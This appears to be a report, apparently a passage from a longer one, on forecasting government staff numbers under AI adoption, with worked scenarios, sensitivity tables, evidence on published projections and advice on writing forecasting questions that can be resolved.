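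*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports that average processing time fell by 18.2% in one Brazilian government office and by 50% in another after staff learned a structured way of using AI. The study had no comparison offices, so other changes in the same months could have contributed. It also measured elapsed days (from 34 to 17 in the second office) instead of staff hours.

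For a staged comparison to be sound, several things have to hold:

- Hours per case followed the same trend in both groups before the system arrived.
- The agency picked the order of offices by lot, or at least did not start with its best managers.
- The offices did not send difficult cases to one another.
- The agency counted overtime and contractors, and judged errors by one checklist.
- The comparison lasted long enough for appeals to come in.

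It also needs many offices, because results can differ as widely as they did between Social Security's two pilot offices in 1985. If the standard deviation between offices were 20 percentage points, which is less than those two offices suggest, an agency would need about 63 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10% saving. Social Security has some 1,200 field offices, which is more than enough. A ministry with one headquarters could instead introduce the system in stages, by team or by type of case.

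The best example of such a comparison in a benefits agency comes from Indiana. In 2007 the state handed the running of its welfare system to IBM, which replaced local caseworkers with websites and call centres. The state ended the arrangement in 2009, when it had reached 59 of 92 counties, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares these counties with the rest, after checking that enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change. One year after the change, enrolment was 15% lower in food aid, 24% lower in cash aid for families and 4% lower in Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people.

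After Indiana outsourced and automated its benefits administration, applicants had to do alone much of what caseworkers had helped with, and many dropped out. At renewal, needier people tended to be the ones who lost benefits. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties four years after the state scrapped the system. An official who tracked only staff hours might have counted the smaller caseload as a saving, so a staged comparison should include the number of eligible people who receive the benefit. The study measures the effect of outsourcing and automation together, and a better-run system might have had better results.

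Agencies sometimes create a fair comparison by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large American county where a technical constraint let child protection staff see a computer's risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 observations from one office between 2020 and 2023. Such a comparison can fail if staff apply what they learn in the morning to their afternoon work.

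VA was in a position to run a staged test in 2023, when its blood pressure tool was running at 16 sites. Its inspector general recommended that VA study whether the automated process was faster and better than the traditional one, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*.

### Changed labels, late damage and early credit

Renaming a job can look like substitution. If an agency renames its claims clerks "AI quality reviewers", adverts for clerks disappear and adverts for reviewers increase, even though the same people spend the same hours on each claim. Hours per type of case are harder to distort by renaming. Official categories also change. In 2025 OPM moved dismissals for poor performance and misconduct into "other separations", a category that also includes deaths, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce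 changes under DOGE*. Anyone using these data to find out how people left needs to check that the categories match from year to year.

Damage from a budget cut often appears late. Most of the American staff departures came in 2025, but an annual scorecard of public satisfaction with federal services did not show its first overall fall in five years until October 2026 (Heckman 2026, *Federal workforce cuts linked to lower satisfaction scores across government services*). That same month, GAO reported that housing organisations were finding it harder to reach staff in time at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had lost 30.5% of its workforce (Newhouse 2026, *HUD’s staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*). OPM's inspector general still listed staffing losses among the agency's top management problems for fiscal 2027 (Federal News Network 2026, *OPM staffing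 losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds*). At Social Security in the 1980s, service improved in the first year of cuts but was clearly worse several years later. A forecaster should not count a staff reduction as substitution until quality has held for at least two years.

Agencies also have a reason to credit AI for cuts they had already decided on, since "modernisation" is easier to defend than a smaller budget. The order of events usually shows whether AI deserves the credit. A department's claim is credible if it measured a fall in hours per case before it set its staffing target. The Dutch cabinet set its target first, so ministries would have to start recording hours per case before the new systems arrive to show how much of the cut AI makes possible.

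## How can these pieces be combined into a headcount forecast?

A headcount forecast needs five estimates: how fast the workload grows, how much of the work AI could do, how much of that will actually reduce staff hours, how quickly agencies install the systems, and how fast staff can leave. Cuts that ministers order for reasons unrelated to AI need a separate estimate, because they don't depend on any of the five.

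### The calculation

The forecast starts from the base rate, which is the average yearly change in staff numbers over a long stretch of the past. This rate depends heavily on the period chosen. The British civil service grew by about 3% a year over the past decade, but it had lost a fifth of its staff in the six years before that, so it has grown by only about 7% since 2010, or 0.4% a year. For a service with 100,000 staff today, the past decade's rate would give 130,000 in 2035, and the rate since 2010 would give 104,000.

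The base rate also helps estimate workload growth. If staff numbers grew by 1% a year while ordinary software made each official slightly more productive, the workload grew by a little more than 1% a year. A forecaster who uses past headcount growth in place of workload growth has therefore already counted the gains from ordinary software, and should include only the additional saving from AI.

The fall in hours per case is the product of three shares. Exposure is the share of the work that AI could do. The realised share is the part of the exposed work that turns into fewer staff hours, after officials have checked the output and managers have combined the scattered minutes saved. The deployed share is the part of the exposed work for which agencies have a system in daily use by a given year.

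**staff needed after n years = starting staff × (1 + workload growth)ⁿ × (1 − exposure × realised share × deployed share)**

Finally, the forecaster compares this figure with the lowest number that attrition allows, and takes the higher of the two.

### A service of 100,000 staff

Suppose a service has 100,000 full-time equivalent staff in 2026 and its workload grows by 1% a year. In the central case, AI could do 36% of the work, close to the average that Ledingham and colleagues found for Britain, and the service achieves half of that potential. Hours per case would then fall by 18% once every system was in place. With 40% deployed by 2030, they fall by 7.2%. The workload grows by 4.1% over the four years, so the service needs 100,000 × 1.041 × 0.928, or about 96,600 staff in 2030.

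| | Central, 2030 | Central, 2035 | Fast, 2030 | Fast, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 36% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Realised share | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Deployed share | 40% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Fall in hours per case | 7.2% | 16.2% | 24% | 48% |
| Staff needed | 96,600 | 91,700 | 79,100 | 56,900 |
| Lowest number through attrition | 88,500 | 76,000 | 88,500 | 76,000 |
| Forecast | 96,600 | 91,700 | 88,500 | 76,000 |

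The attrition row assumes that 6% of staff leave each year and the service refills half of their posts. In the central case, staff numbers fall by about 1% a year, half the rate of the Dutch plan, and attrition can easily achieve that. In the fast case, the work shrinks much faster than attrition can reduce staff, and by 2035 the service employs about 19,000 more people than its cases require.

The limit in the fast case depends partly on the service's own choices. If it refilled no posts, attrition would reduce its headcount to 78,100 in 2030 and 57,300 in 2035, almost exactly the number it needs. But few services could do that, because many leavers would hold posts that AI had not affected. The service could also pay people to leave. A British exit costs about £63,000, so removing the 9,400 surplus staff in 2030 would cost about £600 million.

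The forecast also has to calculate attrition year by year, because a service that doesn't reduce its staff in 2027 because its systems aren't ready cannot catch up later by attrition alone. If deployment in the fast case began slowly, at 5% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, staff numbers would be about 90,000 in 2030 instead of 88,500.

The most doubtful central assumption is 40% deployment by 2030. Deployment would have to rise by ten percentage points a year from now on, but a case system chosen today typically takes about five years to start reducing the staff needed. The service would therefore have to get most of the way with systems it has already bought. If deployment reached only 20%, the service would need 100,300 staff in 2030, slightly more than it has now. AI saves more work than workload growth adds only if deployment passes about 22%.

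### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their central values. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence described earlier.

| Input | Central value | Range | Staff needed, 2030 | Staff needed, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 36% | 27% to 60% | 98,400 to 91,600 | 96,100 to 79,800 |
| Realised share | 50% | 15% to 80% | 101,800 to 92,100 | 104,100 to 81,000 |
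| Deployed share | 40%, then 90% | 10%, then 50%, to 50%, then 100% | 102,200 to 94,700 | 99,500 to 89,700 |
| Workload growth | 1% a year | 2% to 0% a year | 100,400 to 92,800 | 100,100 to 83,800 |

The realised share affects the forecast most in both years because it has the widest range relative to its size. The formula multiplies the three shares, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. The low value of 15% is roughly what the British Copilot trials imply, since a saving of 5.9% of the working day is about a sixth of 36%. The central value is closer to the Social Security Administration's experience in 1985, when new systems delivered 56% of the saving it had budgeted for.

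Workload growth matters almost as much and gets far less attention. Growth of just under 2% a year cancels the whole saving in the central case, in both 2030 and 2035. Deployment matters about as much as workload in 2030 but much less by 2035, when most systems should be running even if some are late.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. It found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. In the formula, this similarly corresponds to disagreement about the realised and deployed shares more than about exposure.

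### Cuts that ministers order

Staff cuts ordered by governments belong in a separate branch of the forecast, with its own probability. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have all ordered or planned large savings on staff since 2025. This suggests a fairly high chance, say 60%, that ministers will order a large cut in any given service by 2030.

Governments do not always carry out the cuts they order. Of the seven programmes in earlier sections with a known result, four went through: the Social Security plan of 1985, the British welfare department's cuts in the 2000s, British austerity after 2010 and the American reduction of 2025. The Dutch programmes of 2007 and 2013 and the British target of 2022 failed or were only partly carried out. This small sample probably overstates how often governments deliver, since people write more about cuts that happened. The Institute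 for Government writes that headcount targets "do not work". Assuming a one-half chance of delivery gives the ordered-cut branch a probability of 30%.

A fall of 12% by 2030 is reasonable in size. The large American agencies lost close to that share in 2025, within about a year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group in Washington, describes that as the largest one-year federal reduction in more than 75 years, leaving aside the end of census work, so a forecaster should normally spread the fall over several years.

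Ordered cuts also tend to be partly reversed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires*, the US Department of the Air Force asked for money to hire more than 6,000 civilians in fiscal 2027, a year after its budget request removed about 5,700 full-time jobs. About 70% of the new posts would fill vacancies that the cuts created. In the illustrative service, staff therefore fall to 88,000 in 2030 after the ordered cut and recover to 90,000 by 2035, about halfway back to the number the work requires.

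The other 70% has to be divided among the outcomes without an ordered cut. One plausible division gives three-tenths of it to a case with little substitution (a realised share of 15%), half to the central case and a fifth to the fast case.

| Branch | Probability | Staff, 2030 | Staff, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered cut | 30% | 88,000 | 90,000 |
| No ordered cut, little substitution | 21% | 101,800 | 104,100 |
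| No ordered cut, central case | 35% | 96,600 | 91,700 |
| No ordered cut, fast case, limited by attrition | 14% | 88,500 | 76,000 |
| Weighted average | | 94,000 | 91,600 |

The average for 2030 is misleading if quoted alone, because no branch produces it. The 44% chance that the service has fewer than 90,000 staff in 2030 is more useful, and about two-thirds of that chance comes from the ordered cut. The lowest figure for 2035 comes from AI, in a case that has only a 14% chance in this forecast.

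### Published projections

Official American projections show a smaller decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows federal jobs falling by 3.4% between 2025 and 2035. Office and administrative support jobs across the whole economy fall by 4.0%, or 752,100, the steepest fall of any major occupational group, partly because of AI. The Bureau projects that state and local government jobs, which include much benefits work, will grow by 0.9%.

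The method behind these figures assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, and says it has no data on how AI would affect productivity in different industries. The projections are therefore most useful as a baseline that already includes ordinary computerisation.

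The federal projection also implies a rise in employment from the present level. A loss of 98,500 jobs is 3.4% of about 2.9 million, which leaves roughly 2.8 million in 2035. That is about 4% more than the 2.68 million USAFacts reports for September 2026. Much of the difference comes from the base year, because most deferred resignations took effect only at the end of September 2025.

Budget documents give staff numbers for a single year and seldom derive them from the work to be done. The White House's *Management* (2026), a chapter of the fiscal 2027 budget, sets out a policy of removing "non-essential" jobs and limiting hiring. It mentions AI separately, as a way to make services faster. The same budget would cut the Department of Labor from 12,988 full-time staff to 10,740, or 17.3%, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions. The administration had sought essentially the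 same reduction a year earlier, so such a figure is better treated as an opening position in negotiations with Congress than as a forecast.

In Britain, Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* reports an estimate that the planned savings on administration would require between 29,000 and 40,000 job cuts, or 5.5% to 7.6% of the civil service. The voluntary exits that departments had planned by August 2025 would cover less than a third of the lower figure. Sources differ on the deadline. The National Audit Office dates the full 16% budget cut to 2029–30, with at least 11% due a year earlier, whereas ICAEW puts all of it before the end of March 2029.

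Forecasting platforms do allow for AI. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities and build a public record of accuracy, has no question on government clerks. The nearest group in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is financial specialists, which include tax examiners in the official American classification. On 5 December 2026 the median forecast for this group was close to the central case.

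| | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative service, central case (from 2026) | −3.4% | −8.3% |
| Financial specialists, US, Metaculus (from 2025) | −3.3% | −9.7% |
| All US employment, Metaculus (from 2025) | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Office and administrative support, US, Bureau of Labor Statistics (from 2025) | – | −4.0% |
| Federal government excluding the post, Bureau of Labor Statistics (from 2025) | – | −3.9% |

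The agreement with Metaculus is somewhat reassuring, but the forecast there is very uncertain. The middle half of the combined forecast for financial specialists in 2035 runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 4%, and only 48 people had contributed to it.

The forecasts of job losses have also become smaller, even though AI has improved greatly. In the first round, earlier in 2026, forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035, according to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. By December the average expected fall for the three occupations expected to shrink most was 9.6%. The later forecasters may be different people, and they may also have noticed that employment was holding up better than AI's progress would suggest.

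Metaculus also asks about total employment if AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level. The median forecast for 2035 is a rise of 0.7%, compared with a fall of 2.2% without that condition, so the forecasters seem to attribute about three percentage points to further progress in AI. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, so the difference is approximate.

Respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues also expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 while the economy stayed close to its historical path. In one scenario, AI surpasses clerical workers and customer service agents by 2030, at no greater cost and with equal reliability. Even in that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from 62% now to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. Headcount in government offices could still fall much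 more steeply, since clerks an agency doesn't hire can find work elsewhere.

### How fast agents are improving

The strongest reason to expect more substitution than in the central case is how fast AI agents are learning to do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest model, roughly sixteen times the best score about a year earlier.

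There are several reasons to apply that pace to government. The projects are complete pieces of work, as benefit claims are, and many are more varied than a routine claim. An agency that has already connected a model to its records can often switch to a better one without repeating the whole installation. The 36% exposure figure is also out of date. Raising exposure to 60% and keeping everything else at its central value takes the illustrative service to 91,600 in 2030 and 79,800 in 2035.

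Reliability is the main difficulty. When an agent gets 41% of its work right, somebody has to find out which 41%. Suppose a claim takes an official 1.5 hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the official redoes every failed claim from the beginning:

| Claims the agent gets right | Average staff hours per claim | Change from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.96 | +31% |
| 15.8% | 1.76 | +18% |
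| 41.3% | 1.38 | −8% |
| 80% | 0.80 | −47% |

The agent wastes staff time if its success rate is below one in three, and savings grow quickly above that rate. The Remote Labor Index percentages are a substitute for success rates on claims, which nobody has measured in a comparable way, and an agency would start with the claims its agent handles best. Even so, the pattern supports both sides of the argument, because agents could improve for a year without freeing any official's time, and their next improvements could then save far more than the last ones did.

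Better agents do not remove the delays from contracts, old software and redesign, and law or appeals may still require a person on difficult cases. Even jobs that technology has made pointless can take time to disappear. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster at Metaculus, notes in the introduction to the hub that employment in photographic processing took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015. That is a fall of about 13% a year, roughly twice as fast as staff needs fall in the fast case and faster than attrition could reduce staff in most agencies.

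On balance, the pace of AI improvement should change the exposure and realised shares a lot, but deployment before 2030 only a little. This is a good reason to widen the forecast range for 2035. For 2030, the systems that agencies have already bought are a better guide than the latest AI test scores.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

A forecast is of little use if nobody can later check whether it was right. In Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, 15 forecasters gave a median estimate that AI systems "performing end-to-end labor" will have replaced 9.75% of workers in 2030. No statistical office counts replaced workers, so the people judging the answer would have to decide what "replaced" means.

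A better template is Good Judgment Open's question *How many civilian federal employees, excluding the US Postal Service* (2025). It asked for the number in December 2025 and took the answer from a named Bureau of Labor Statistics series as first published, so nobody could dispute the result. It also gave the starting level of 2,415,800 and offered 11 ranges. The answer fell between 2.125 and 2.2 million, a drop of 9% to 12%. The crowd's final forecast gave that range a 55% chance, which is less impressive than it sounds because figures for most of the year were already public by then.

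The British example given earlier, the FTE staff of the Department for Work and Pensions in June 2030, would need to name the first ONS release for that quarter as its source. It also needs a few rules for things that could go wrong:

- If the government merges or splits the department, as happened to Business and Trade, the question counts the staff doing its 2026 functions, or becomes void if no official source separates them.
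- If the ONS stops the series, the Cabinet Office's annual count for the nearest date replaces it.
- Later revisions do not change the answer.
- If official categories change, the question keeps the old ones. For its occupation questions, Metaculus converts any new classification back to the 2025 version.

A second question could ask for staff hours per claim in the same month, if the department agrees to publish them. If it does not, a conditional question helps to separate the branches, such as one asking for the June 2030 figure if no government has announced a cut of 5% or more by then.

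### When to update

A forecaster should revisit the inputs at fixed times, such as after each budget and annual AI inventory, and also after an election. The formula shows how much each kind of news would change the forecast for the illustrative service.

| News | Input that changes | Effect on staff in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points more of the exposed work deployed by 2030 | Deployed share | −1,900 |
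| New ratings put exposure ten points higher | Exposure | −2,100 |
| Hours per case show ten points more realised | Realised share | −1,500 |
| Workload grows one point a year faster | Workload growth | +3,900 |
| An ordered cut becomes ten points likelier | Branch probability | −850 on average |

A single new model rarely justifies changing the 2030 figure, since older and newer versions of the same models differed by about ten points of exposure in the British ratings. Claims growth of 5% instead of 1% in one year would add about twice as many staff as a ten-point rise in exposure would remove.

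New headcount figures need the most care because different causes can produce the same number. Suppose the service has 94,000 staff in 2028, when the central case predicts about 98,300. Either a steady ordered cut or the fast case limited by attrition would have brought the service to about 94,000. On the probabilities above, the ordered cut is about twice as likely to be the explanation. But the ordered cut leads to 90,000 staff in 2035, and the fast case leads to 76,000. Before changing the 2035 forecast, the forecaster should check whether overtime and backlogs have risen and which posts the service has stopped refilling.
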